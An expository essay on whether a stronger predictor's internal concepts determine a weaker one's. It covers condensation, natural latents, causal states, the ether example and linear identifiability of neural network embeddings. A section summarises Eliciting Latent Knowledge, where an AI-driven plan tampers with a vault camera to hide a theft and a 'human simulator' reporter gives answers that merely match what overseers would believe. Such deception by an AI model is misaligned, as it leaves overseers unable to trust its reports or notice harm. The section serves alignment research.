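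The Ising model is harder still. It is a standard model of magnets in which each atom's spin points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Near the critical temperature, large regions of spins pointing one way contain islands pointing the other way, which contain smaller islands, with no gap between scales. Physicists describe such systems with coarse-grained variables and have various schemes for choosing them. Nobody has yet worked out how closely the objectivity theorem would relate the variables of one scheme to those of another.

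### Natural latents as a special case

The natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell correspond to the simplest kind of condensation. For a natural latent over any number of observables, this condensation has the natural latent at the label containing all of them, a copy of each observable at that observable's own label, and nothing at any other label. If the mediation and redundancy errors are at most ε, every score is within 2ε of the true entropy. The shared latent has nothing above it, so in the exact case the correspondence theorem matches it on its own. This reproduces the result that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other.

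In the other direction, one condensation contains many natural latents. The latents that contribute to all nine points of one cluster are the group's location, the cluster's location and the shape. Together they mediate between the points, and the two locations can be read from any single point, but the shape can't. This doesn't work for the 18 points of a whole group, because the two clusters add structure that only some of the points share. Bundling every latent that contributes to at least two of the 18 points gives a weaker kind of natural latent. It still mediates between the points, but reading it may take 17 of them rather than one. In the example of the three people and their coins, the bundle is all three coins, which any two people can read together.

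### Assumptions that remain

Natural latents are a special case of condensation, so condensation is just as sensitive to small disagreements. In the original channel example, Alice's system has a million-bit latent shared by both observables and Bob's has an empty one, yet each system scores almost perfectly under its owner's probabilities.

How the world is divided into observables also matters more than before, because the labels depend on it. Demski prefers to treat the observables as questions that already interest both agents, since splitting the world into variables is itself a conceptual choice. Two agents with very different interests might not start from the same list.

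Demski also doubts that the score is a good model of thinking. It ignores how much computation is needed, and the rule that a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag seems artificial to him, although the results depend on it. If the clerk could choose notebooks freely and storage did not count toward the score, the best arrangement would be a separate compressed answer to every possible question, with no shared concepts. He suggests counting storage as well as retrieval, but nobody has shown that a correspondence theorem would still hold after that change.

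The version of the theory for particular strings of data also has a problem with fractions of a bit. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. A thousand such bits compress to about 881, but a separate latent for each takes at least one whole bit, or 1,000 in total. One must either leave out the 70% figure, although it is the sort of shared fact the theory should find, or store the bits in small groups, so that answering a question about one bit requires reading its whole group.

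The theory doesn't include a method for finding a good condensation, and 36 observables already allow about 69 billion labels. Kirchner made a first attempt to score concepts taken from small language models, comparing sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis (PCA). Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activity with features that are mostly switched off, while PCA finds the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the score of the true concepts. It also scored higher than PCA on the openings of children's stories. PCA scored higher on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder split that concept into many yes-or-no features.

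On random passages of web text, neither method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner blames his choice of observables, since the fifth word of one passage has little in common with the fifth word of another. He hasn't yet tested the correspondence itself, which would mean independently extracting two systems of concepts that both score well and checking whether each determines the other.

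## What changes when one predictor is much stronger

A much stronger predictor has usually seen more evidence than a weaker one, so its predictions are sharper and the two no longer agree on the observables. Their disagreement is often too large for the bound on near agreement to help. Suppose Alice and Bob start with the same uniform prior over a coin's bias, and Bob then watches 1,000 flips that Alice doesn't see. If 700 of them land heads, he gives the next flip a 0.70 probability of heads, while she still gives it 0.50. Over the next two batches of 1,000 flips, her predictions diverge from his by about 290 bits. Her concept is the median of the first batch, which contains at most 1 bit, so a 290-bit bound on the uncertainty about it is useless.

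### Comparing predictors before the extra evidence

The comparison works better if it starts before Bob's extra flips, when Alice and Bob agree exactly. His sharper predictions average out to hers if each record of 1,000 flips is weighted by how likely he was to see it, so the record can be treated as one of Bob's latents. The record and the bias together mediate between the two later batches. The central theorem therefore applies again, and the bound on the uncertainty about Alice's median returns to 0.12 bits.

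Bob's record is another batch of flips from the same coin, so it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, exactly as the second batch does. His record therefore nearly determines Alice's concept before anyone flips either batch.

Without this step, a search of Bob's model could miss the concept. If his evidence gave him the exact bias, the two later batches would be independent for him, and an empty latent would mediate between them. Someone who looked only at the quantities Bob was still uncertain about would not find the bias, because it would be a fixed number in his model. The same would happen to temperature if Bob had a thermometer in the gas.

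The guarantee holds on average over the records Bob might have seen, but the uncertainty can be much larger for particular records. If 500 of his 1,000 flips landed heads, the coin is probably close to fair. Even knowing the exact bias would then leave about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with 0.04 bits on average. If the average uncertainty is ε, a record with probability *p* can leave uncertainty of up to ε/*p*.

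The two predictors must also have agreed at the start, and being close may not be enough. In the small-divergence version of the channel example, Alice's and Bob's predictions diverged by only 0.039 bits. If both now see the first 20 bits of a message arrive intact, Alice becomes 99.9% sure that the channel works, while Bob still gives it about one chance in a billion. Their predictions for the rest of the message then diverge by about 30 bits.

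Some predictors are stronger because they compute more from the same evidence. Alice might consider all ten digits equally likely for the millionth decimal place of √2, while Bob has calculated it. Bob has no extra evidence to set aside. One can still compare them on other observables where their predictions match, but that comparison leaves out the questions on which Bob is better.

If Bob's latent determines Alice's concept, then that latent combined with anything else he learns also determines it. But a stronger predictor may replace its old latents instead of adding to them, and the guarantee covers the new ones only if they meet its conditions too. The guarantee also applies in only one direction, from Bob's latents to Alice's concept, so she may be unable to work out most of what he knows.

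### Causal states

The central theorem lets Bob use any latent that mediates. A predictor that works forward in time has less freedom, because it must compute its internal state from the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, worked out what all optimal predictors of this kind have in common. They grouped a process's possible pasts into causal states, with two pasts in the same state if and only if they lead to the same prediction about the future (*What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?*, 2026).

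Take a sequence of 0s and 1s in which a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. Only the last symbol affects the future, so there are two causal states. Several predictors of this sequence are possible:

| What the predictor stores | Entropy of its state (bits) | Uncertainty about the next symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.918 |
| The last symbol | 0.918 | 0.667 |
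| The last two symbols | 1.585 | 0.667 |
| The last ten symbols | 6.918 | 0.667 |

The last three predict equally well, and each of their states determines the last symbol. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the general result that the state of any optimal predictor determines the causal state. If a predictor's state combines pasts that have different distributions over futures, its prediction is a blend of those distributions. The blend has more entropy than its parts have on average, so the predictor does worse, like the one in the first row. An optimal predictor can therefore subdivide the causal states but can't merge them.

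The proof doesn't work in reverse, because the last symbol doesn't determine the last ten. But if an optimal predictor's state has no more entropy than the causal state, the two are the same up to relabelling, except possibly for pasts with probability zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that if predictors didn't have to be minimal, one could elaborate their internal states forever without changing the process they generate.

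A causal state is in effect a label for a probability distribution over futures. Two predictors that make equal predictions must therefore both have that distribution in some form, but without further assumptions they need not share anything else. If Alice computes a concept from the past, she can recover it from every equally good predictor as long as any two pasts that differ in the concept also give different distributions over futures. If two pasts differ in the concept but give the same distribution, a predictor that stores only the causal state can't tell them apart. In the example above, "the last symbol was a 1" meets this condition, but "the last two symbols were both 0" does not.

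This is compatible with the earlier result that only redundant latents are guaranteed to be recoverable. Let X1 be the past and X2 the future. The causal state mediates between them, and the past determines it, but the future often doesn't. In the example, someone who saw the whole future would still have 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the current state. The earlier result allowed Bob to use X2 itself as his latent, but a predictor can't store a future it hasn't seen. Requiring Bob's state to come from the past removes one of the two redundancy conditions, so more concepts are recoverable.

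In a process that repeats exactly, the causal state can be determined from either the past or the future, so it is an exact natural latent. If a bell rings every seventh day, for example, the causal state is the position in the cycle, which has an entropy of 2.8 bits.

The theorem applies to predictors that match on futures of every length. Predicting only whether the bell will ring tomorrow requires a single yes-or-no fact with an entropy of 0.59 bits. If Alice tracks the whole cycle and agrees with Bob only about tomorrow, she may not be able to recover her day count from his state.

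### The ether and the refractive index

Stronger theories have replaced weaker ones that made good predictions many times in the history of science. In the 1820s, the physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a piece of glass reflects. He treated light as a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled space. In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light is a wave in the electromagnetic field, and modern physics has no elastic ether.

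Both theories predict that the glass reflects a fraction ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))² of the light that hits it head-on, where *n* is the refractive index of the glass. With *n* = 1.5, this is (0.5/2.5)², or 4%. The theories also agree at other angles. At 45 degrees, both predict that the glass reflects 9.2% of light polarized in one direction and 0.8% of light polarized at right angles to it.

The refractive index is a good candidate for a concept that a successor must keep. Suppose someone measures the share of light that a piece of unknown glass reflects and the angle at which a ray travels inside it. If the glass reflects 4%, then *n* = (1 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 1.5. If a ray that enters at 45 degrees continues at 28.1 degrees, then *n* = sin 45°/sin 28.1°, which is also 1.5. Either measurement is enough to calculate the index, so the index is redundant up to measurement error. Any theory that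 fully explains why the two measurements are related must therefore contain the index in some form.

These measurements don't determine the density of the ether. The speed of a wave in an elastic solid depends on the ratio of stiffness to density. Light travels 1.5 times slower in glass than in empty space, so the ratio must be 2.25 times smaller there. Fresnel assumed that the ether was equally stiff everywhere and 2.25 times denser in glass. Other ether theorists assumed that it had the same density everywhere and was less stiff in glass. Physicists now take 2.25 to be the relative permittivity of the glass, as in Maxwell's theory, which measures how strongly the glass responds to the electric field of the light.

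In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) made the ether a central example in an argument against scientific realism. Realists such as Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd held that the success of a mature theory is evidence that its central terms refer to real things, and that later theories should retain them. Laudan listed a dozen successful theories whose central terms, as far as we know, refer to nothing. They included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of combustion and the caloric theory of heat. Ether theories had even correctly predicted surprising results, such as Fresnel's bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. Laudan suspected, without counting, that for every successful theory whose central terms refer to real things, there were half a dozen whose terms don't.

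He also argued that relativity could not contain ether physics as a limiting case, because relativity has no variable for the ether's density. His definition of a limiting case requires that, under suitable conditions, the later theory give every variable of the earlier theory nearly the same value as the earlier theory does.

This definition requires more than a mapping. Bob may have no variable for temperature and still be able to determine it from the particles' trajectories, so a variable can be missing from a theory's vocabulary without being lost. The ether's density is lost, however, because the observations that Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories both predict never determined its value. Laudan also pointed out that new theories sometimes fail to explain things the old ones explained. In those cases, the theories don't agree on the observables, and no mapping is guaranteed.

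In 1989, the philosopher John Worrall responded to arguments like Laudan's with structural realism, which accepts the mathematical structure of successful theories but not their account of what the world is made of. He wrote of the change from Fresnel to Maxwell that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) recounts. The entry gives a similar example from chemistry. Chemists who believed in phlogiston already classed burning, breathing and the conversion of metals into powdery oxides as one kind of process, with the smelting of ore as its reverse. Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept this classification and dropped phlogiston.

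Some realists say the word "ether" always referred to the electromagnetic field. Laudan objected that if a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena it was introduced to explain, it can hardly fail to refer. This dispute doesn't affect whether one predictor's latent can be recovered from another's, because on either account Maxwell's theory determines the refractive index but not the ether's density.

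Lyons (2016) argued that structural realists must identify the structure they mean and show that scientists used it to derive the successful predictions. Otherwise they could call whatever survived "structure" in hindsight. The redundancy condition could help identify the structure because one can check it without knowing the successor theory. A physicist in the 1830s could have noticed that reflection and refraction each give the refractive index but not the ether's density. The result still depends on which observables one chooses and on whether the future theory fully explains the link between them. Wentworth and Lorell don't try this check on a historical case.

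### Newton's potential in general relativity

General relativity preserves more of the theory it replaced. It describes gravity with ten numbers at each point of space and time, which together make up the metric. Where gravity is weak and objects move slowly, one of these numbers differs from its value in empty space by 2Φ/c², where Φ is Newton's gravitational potential and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface, the difference is about 1.4 parts in a billion. Anyone who knows the metric can therefore calculate Newton's potential. The full metric can't always be calculated from the potential, which doesn't include, for example, how the Earth's rotation drags nearby space around with it.

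The predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity for the solar system agree only approximately. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates, and general relativity predicts 43 arcseconds more rotation per century than Newton's theory does. The naked eye cannot resolve angles smaller than about 60 arcseconds, so the theories would have been practically equivalent for an observer without a telescope. Close to a black hole they disagree completely, and there is no reason to expect Newton's potential to have a counterpart there.

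Newton also believed in absolute space, in which every object has a true velocity. But adding the same velocity to every object changes none of his theory's predictions. General relativity has no counterpart to this true velocity. This is expected, because histories that differ only in true velocity lead to the same observable future and so belong to the same causal state.

### Mappings that nobody can compute

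A stronger predictor's latent can determine a weaker predictor's concept, yet a one-way function can make that concept hard to compute from the latent. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this obstacle. For example, let *p* be a prime number, and choose at random either the lower or the upper half of the numbers from 1 to *p* − 1. X1 and X2 are independent draws from that half. The choice of half is an exact natural latent, and Alice uses it as her concept.

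Bob encodes X1 by raising a fixed number to the power X1 and keeping the remainder after division by *p*. For example, if *p* is 23, the fixed number is 5 and X1 is 9, he calculates 5⁹ = 1,953,125, which leaves a remainder of 11. Every value of X1 gives a different remainder, so 11 determines 9 and therefore the lower half. His latent mediates exactly and leaves no uncertainty about Alice's concept.

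With *p* = 23, Alice can decode the number by trying all 22 possibilities. With a carefully chosen prime of many hundreds of digits, no published method lets an ordinary computer do this in a reasonable time. Cryptographers call a one-way function like this, which only rearranges the possible values, a one-way permutation. Such a function may still reveal something about its input. Here, Alice can quickly tell from the remainder whether X1 is odd or even. But a fast method for finding which half of the range contains X1 would also lead to a fast method for finding X1 itself.

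Bob, however, has to predict X2. From the stored 11, he must conclude that X2 is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 11 and can't be larger. If he can draw a single sample from this prediction, say 4, Alice sees that it is in the lower half and has her concept. If he can't, his latent is of little use to him for prediction. Even if he has a secret shortcut for decoding the number, Alice benefits from it through his samples. So a redundant concept can't stay hidden from Alice in a latent that Bob uses to generate predictions she can see.

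The method also works when redundancy is only approximate. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, a sampled X2 has the same relationship to X1 as the real X2, so Alice makes mistakes equally often with either. In the earlier example of Carol's coin, Bob can use the bias to simulate a second batch of flips, and the simulated batch's median predicts the first batch's median as well as a real second batch's would. If he simulates many batches and takes the most common median, his guess is as good as that of someone who knows the exact bias.

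Some predictors can only assign probabilities to outcomes that someone else proposes. If Bob is one of them, Alice can still find out which half he expects by asking him to compare a number from the lower half with one from the upper half. She could need far more questions for a concept with billions of possible values.

Alice's ability to read a concept from Bob's predictions may not show that he shares it. It may be enough for communication, since she gets the right value whenever she needs it. But she would get the same value from a predictor that was just an enormous table of probabilities. The method shows that Bob's latent contains the information, but not that he uses her concept as a unit in his reasoning. If sharing a concept means that each predictor has it as a separate part of its model, Alice would have to examine how Bob arrives at his predictions to know whether he shares hers.

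### Concepts that observations don't fix

A concept can't be read from predictions if the observables don't determine it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example in which an AI system controls a vault that contains a diamond. A predictor takes footage from the vault's camera and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People then judge the plan by the predicted video. But some plans let a thief take the diamond and also tamper with the camera, so that the video looks the same as it would if the diamond were safe.

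The aim is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. One possible reporter, the direct translator, looks up the answer in the predictor's own model of events. Another, the human simulator, uses only the inputs and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The human simulator is much like Alice's method of reading her concept from Bob's samples. Both reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases doesn't favour the translator over the simulator.

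As in the channel example, low average uncertainty doesn't help much. If undetectable tampering is rare, a person who trusts the video is nearly always right, but every mistake is a case where the diamond is gone. Searching for plans whose videos look good makes such cases much more common. If one plan in 10,000 really protects the diamond and one in 1,000 fakes the video, ten of every eleven plans that look successful are fakes.

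Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor probably has the missing information. If it correctly predicts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, its model must reflect the tampering in some way. This is plausible for the tampering but less so for the theft. Once the camera shows only a recording, taking the diamond no longer changes the video. Histories with and without the theft then belong to the same causal state for the video, and a predictor that kept only this state would not represent the difference. Accurate video predictions therefore don't guarantee that a predictor represents the theft, though a real one might, perhaps because it simulates the whole room.

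Translation may become harder as the predictor gets stronger, even when the predictor has the relevant information. A person might represent the diamond's location as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The translator then has to search all those points for the diamond, and the translation can become even longer if the predictor works with molecules, atoms or fields. The human simulator needs only a model of how people reason, which stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. So a training method that favours simple reporters could work with a small predictor but select the human simulator with a large one.

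Favouring fast reporters is more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the simulator has to reason from the video each time. But this works only if training includes questions that are hard to answer from the video and easy to answer from the predictor's model. A question about an encrypted message might not help, because both reporters might fail to answer it. Christiano and colleagues left open whether anyone could design a suitable set of questions.

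They also consider a worse case, in which the best predictive model has no variables for familiar things like diamonds and thieves. They think a neat mismatch, such as a predictor that reasons entirely in terms of atoms, is unlikely. They worry more about messy mismatches that people wouldn't recognize as a different set of concepts. Even then, they hope that people who studied the model long enough would find the right correspondence between its concepts and human ones, and see that it was correct.

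Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its answers would vary with the internal state but contain no information about the diamond beyond what a viewer could infer.

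More observables would help. If the predictor also had to predict what a jeweller would find on examining the stone, Alice could sample that prediction and learn whether the diamond was still there. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough planner could deceive those too.

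## Equal outputs and internal representations in neural networks

Many neural networks use the same formula in their last step, which gives a stronger guarantee than the theorems about mediation and redundancy do. If two such networks assign exactly the same probabilities, the final representation of each is a linear transformation of the other's, so a mapping between them exists and is easy to calculate. But the guarantee covers only the last layer, and it can fail when the probabilities are only nearly equal.

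### From vectors to probabilities

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to every label. In both cases, the network converts its input *x* into a vector f(x), the input embedding, which is its representation at the last layer. It also has a vector g(y), the output embedding, for each possible output *y*. The dot product f(x) · g(y) is the output's score, or logit. The softmax formula turns scores into probabilities:

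p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all outputs y′).

Suppose a classifier has two-dimensional embeddings and four labels. Its output embeddings all have length 3 and point east for "cat", north for "dog", west for "ship" and south for "truck". If a picture's input embedding has length 1 and points east, the four scores are 3, 0, −3 and 0. The classifier then gives "cat" a probability of 90.7%, "dog" and "truck" 4.5% each, and "ship" 0.2%.

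*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) lists GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers among the networks that fit this formula. The formula doesn't restrict how a network computes f(x), so two networks that fit it can have entirely different architectures up to the last layer.

### Why equal probabilities force a linear relation

Some changes to the embeddings don't affect the probabilities. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every input embedding and halving it in every output embedding leaves all the dot products the same. Roeder and colleagues proved that if the network meets a diversity condition, only linear changes of this kind leave the probabilities the same.

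The condition is that the embeddings use all their dimensions. If there are D dimensions, the differences between output embeddings must span all D, which requires at least D + 1 outputs. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 769 outputs required. Without the condition, some coordinate could be zero in every output embedding. The input embedding could then hold anything in that coordinate, such as the weekday in the coin example, without changing the predictions.

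The proof has four steps:

1. Compare the probability of an output *y* with that of a fixed reference output y0. The sum in the softmax formula cancels, which leaves log[p(y | x)/p(y0 | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y0)).
2. Suppose a second network, with embeddings f′ and g′, assigns the same probabilities. Its log ratios are then the same too, so f(x) · (g(y) − g(y0)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y0)).
3. Choose D outputs for which the differences g(y) − g(y0) are linearly independent. Make these differences the columns of a matrix L, and the second network's differences the columns of L′. The D equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
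4. L is invertible, so f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same matrix for every input.

If the first network's input embeddings also span all D dimensions, A is invertible and the mapping works in both directions.

The proof builds on work in independent component analysis, a method for recovering hidden sources from mixed signals. Hyvärinen and others published a similar theorem in 2018, but it applied only if the hidden sources could be computed from the observations. Roeder and colleagues dropped that assumption and applied the result to language models.

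The earlier theorems guarantee that a mapping exists but don't provide a way to find it. Here, someone with access to both networks can find the mapping by recording the networks' embeddings for D suitable inputs and solving a set of linear equations, so a one-way function can't make this infeasible. For the smallest GPT-2, 768 inputs would be enough.

The first step of the proof also shows that the last layer encodes only the predicted distribution for the next token. The log ratios determine f(x), so two texts with the same next-token probabilities must have the same input embedding. The embedding is therefore like a causal state defined by the next token alone, rather than by the whole future. If a language model represents how a story will end, this affects the last layer only to the extent that it changes the next-token probabilities.

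### Swapping and lengthening the output embeddings

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the linear relation can fail when the KL divergence between two networks is small but not zero. For any positive bound on the divergence, they can construct two networks within that bound whose input embeddings are not related by any linear map.

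The four-label classifier is a simple case of their construction:

1. In the first network, the input embedding of every picture has length 1 and points in the direction of its label.
2. The second network swaps the output embeddings of "ship" and "truck", so that "truck" points west and "ship" south. The input embeddings of ship and truck pictures move with them.
3. Both networks then lengthen all their output embeddings by the same factor and leave the input embeddings unchanged.

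Cat and dog pictures point east and north in both networks. A linear map that leaves east and north unchanged also leaves west unchanged, but the ship pictures have moved from west to south. No linear map can therefore turn one set of embeddings into the other. The predictions nevertheless become more and more alike as the output embeddings get longer:

| Length of output embeddings | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence (bits) | Distance between scores | Mean canonical correlation |
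|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.19 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.02 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.0001 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 99.999997% | 0.0000004 | 25.5 | 0.5 |

The mean canonical correlation measures how closely a linear map can relate two sets of vectors. It is 1 when each set is a linear transformation of the other and 0 when they have no linear relation. Here it is 0.5 because the networks' representations are perfectly correlated along one direction, which separates animals from vehicles, and uncorrelated along the other. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues that used a different swap, the mean correlation stayed at about 0.001 or less while the divergence fell from 1.3 bits to about 0.0001 bits.

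At length 12, the first network gives a cat picture a probability of about 6 in a million of being a truck and 4 in 100 billion of being a ship, and the second network swaps the two. KL divergence weights each disagreement by its probability, so this one adds very little to the total. But the embeddings depend on log ratios of the probabilities, in which unlikely outputs matter as much as likely ones. The same problem arose with the message channel that had a tiny chance of working.

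The swap rules out a linear mapping between the two networks' embeddings, but one can still work out each embedding from the other by checking which label it points to and rotating it accordingly. Some concepts become harder to read, however. In the first network, a straight line separates pictures of cats and trucks from pictures of dogs and ships. In the second, cats and trucks are on opposite sides of the centre, with dogs and ships on the other two sides, so no straight line can separate the two groups.

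Two networks can also make nearly the same predictions when one has lost information that the other keeps. Suppose the first network places indoor cats 20 degrees north of east and outdoor cats 20 degrees south of east, while the second places all cats exactly east. If the output embeddings are the same in both networks and have length 18, the predictions for cat pictures diverge by only about 0.0002 bits. But the second network's last layer no longer distinguishes indoor from outdoor cats at all, a loss of 1 bit if both kinds are equally common. The central theorem doesn't guarantee that the second network has this concept either, because the label contains no information about where the cat is.

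It follows that two networks trained on data where every input has exactly one correct label can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score while their embeddings remain far from linearly related. Language differs because most texts can continue in several ways, and a good model has to get the ratios between the probabilities of the plausible continuations right. But as Nielsen and colleagues point out, often only a few tokens are plausible. The probabilities of all the other tokens then have little effect on the divergence.

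### Distances that count unlikely outputs

Nielsen and colleagues also propose a distance between predictions that does limit how different the embeddings can be. For each output *y*, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log ratio between its probability and that of the reference output. Dividing log probabilities by ψ puts both networks on a common scale. The main part of the distance is the largest value, over the outputs, of the standard deviation across inputs of

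log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y).

The log probabilities of the reference output are compared in the same way. A second part swaps the roles of inputs and outputs, and two terms with very small weights compare the scales themselves. The log-likelihood-variance distance is the maximum of these parts.

If this distance is at most ε, each log ratio in one network has a correlation of at least 1 − 2ε² with the same log ratio in the other. For ε = 0.1, that is at least 0.98. Combining all D dimensions gives the main theorem, that the dissimilarity between the networks' representations is at most 2Dε. The dissimilarity is 0 when the rescaled representations differ at most by a rotation. It can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2D), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for the smallest GPT-2.

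Lengthening the output embeddings can't make this distance small, because ψ grows along with the log ratios. In the simulation, the distance stayed at 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

A follow-up paper by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure. The logit distance, *d*, is the root-mean-square distance between the two networks' lists of scores, after centring the scores to sum to zero for each input. The mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − d²/(Dμ), where μ is the variance of the first network's scores along the weakest of the D directions in which they vary. In the example with ships and trucks, *d* is about 1.4 times the length of the output embeddings. The bound is 0 whatever that length is, while the actual mean canonical correlation is 0.5.

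The follow-up also proves that if a linear function of one network's embedding gives the probabilities of a concept's possible values, the best linear function of the other network's embedding gives nearly the same probabilities. The divergence is at most a constant times d², and the constant is large for concepts that depend on small differences between scores.

KL divergence limits the logit distance d only if both networks give every output at least some minimum probability τ. Even then, d² can be up to 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. A better proof could not lower the factor much, because its dependence on τ is already close to the best possible.

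### Experiments with trained networks

Networks from ordinary training might still avoid these extreme cases. The 2025 paper tests this on ten classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with ten labels. All ten had the same design and two-dimensional embeddings but started from different random values. Pictures with the same label formed clusters arranged around a circle. "Automobile" was next to "truck" and "cat" was next to "dog" in all ten networks, but "airplane" was next to "bird" in only five.

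In one pair of networks, the first placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the second placed them between automobiles and horses. The two performed equally well, with test losses of 1.72 and 1.70 bits per picture, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Their predictions also diverged by about 1.6 bits in either direction, nearly as much as the loss itself. The pair shows that equally accurate networks can have different representations, but not whether this can happen when their predictions nearly agree. Two dimensions are also very few for ten labels. Each label on a circle has only two neighbours, but in nine or more dimensions all ten labels can be equally far apart, which leaves no order to rearrange.

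A second experiment tested whether wider networks are more alike. Nielsen and colleagues drew 20,000 random points in a plane and labelled them by direction, giving opposite slices of the circle the same label. They trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Pairs of wider networks had smaller log-likelihood-variance distances and more similar representations, and both measures varied less between pairs. This happened with 4, 6, 10 and 18 labels. The theorem's bound held wherever it applied, but many pairs were too far apart for it to apply, including all those trained on CIFAR-10.

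The 2026 paper comes closest to the situation of Alice and Bob. It trained a "teacher" network on pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teacher learned to predict both the class and the attribute from a ten-dimensional embedding. "Student" networks then learned to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities, without any information about the attributes. Some students minimized the KL divergence from the teacher, while others minimized the absolute or squared differences between scores. The researchers then tested how well a linear classifier could read the attribute from each network's embedding:

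| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Random guessing would give 3%. The student trained on KL divergence did as well as the teacher on the shared task, but its last layer had lost almost every linear trace of the attribute. The other students kept most of this information, although the attribute was never part of their task, because they had to reproduce the teacher's scores for the wrong classes, which contained information about the attribute.

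The students trained on scores ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence. The second group's poor result therefore reflects a worse match to the teacher as well as a different measure of closeness. A linear classifier could also miss information that a more complex one would find. All the networks extracted features from the pictures with an image model called DINOv2, so the attribute may still have been present in the student's earlier layers.

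### Networks of different sizes

A stronger language model often has larger embeddings than a weaker one. Embeddings in the largest GPT-2 have 1,600 dimensions, compared with 768 in the smallest. The linear identifiability theorem assumes equal dimensions, but the same proof still gives a mapping in the direction Alice needs when they differ.

Let f be the weaker network's input embedding and f′ the stronger one's. The first three steps work as before, except that the columns of L′ are now longer than those of L. L is still square and invertible, so f(x) = Bf′(x) for a fixed rectangular matrix B. The weaker network's last layer is therefore a linear function of the stronger one's. The argument needs the diversity condition only for the weaker network's output embeddings, and the relation holds for any input on which the two networks agree.

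If the stronger network's output embeddings span all 1,600 dimensions, the weaker network's last-layer embeddings of the shared inputs can also be mapped to the stronger network's. The stronger network's last-layer embeddings of those inputs then lie in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions and contain nothing that is missing from the weaker network's. Any deeper understanding of those inputs must be in the stronger network's earlier layers.

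Full agreement is difficult because it must extend to every token, including absurd ones, and the smaller network cannot produce some distributions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that a network needs at least 2*k* dimensions to be able to make any chosen set of *k* tokens equally likely and rule out the rest. By this measure, the limit is 384 tokens for 768 dimensions and 800 tokens for 1,600 dimensions.

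Theory is at an early stage for networks that differ in size and agree only approximately. Nielsen and colleagues give a first bound on canonical correlations for this case. They also trained students with between 2 and 10 dimensions to imitate the ten-dimensional teacher in the bird experiment. Students trained on scores had high canonical correlations at every size, and their attribute accuracy tended to rise with the number of dimensions. Students trained on KL divergence quickly matched the teacher's class accuracy but predicted attributes poorly at every size.

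### Hidden layers

Most of a network's computation takes place in hidden layers before the last one, and equal outputs constrain these layers much less. If one layer applies an invertible transformation and the next undoes it, the output doesn't change, even if the transformation is far from linear. Roeder and colleagues found some evidence of this looser constraint when they compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Representations were much more strongly correlated between models at the last layer than at three earlier layers.

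*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives conditions under which hidden layers are nearly identifiable up to rigid transformations, such as rotations. How closely they can be identified depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances, because a difference shrunk almost to nothing has little effect on the outputs.

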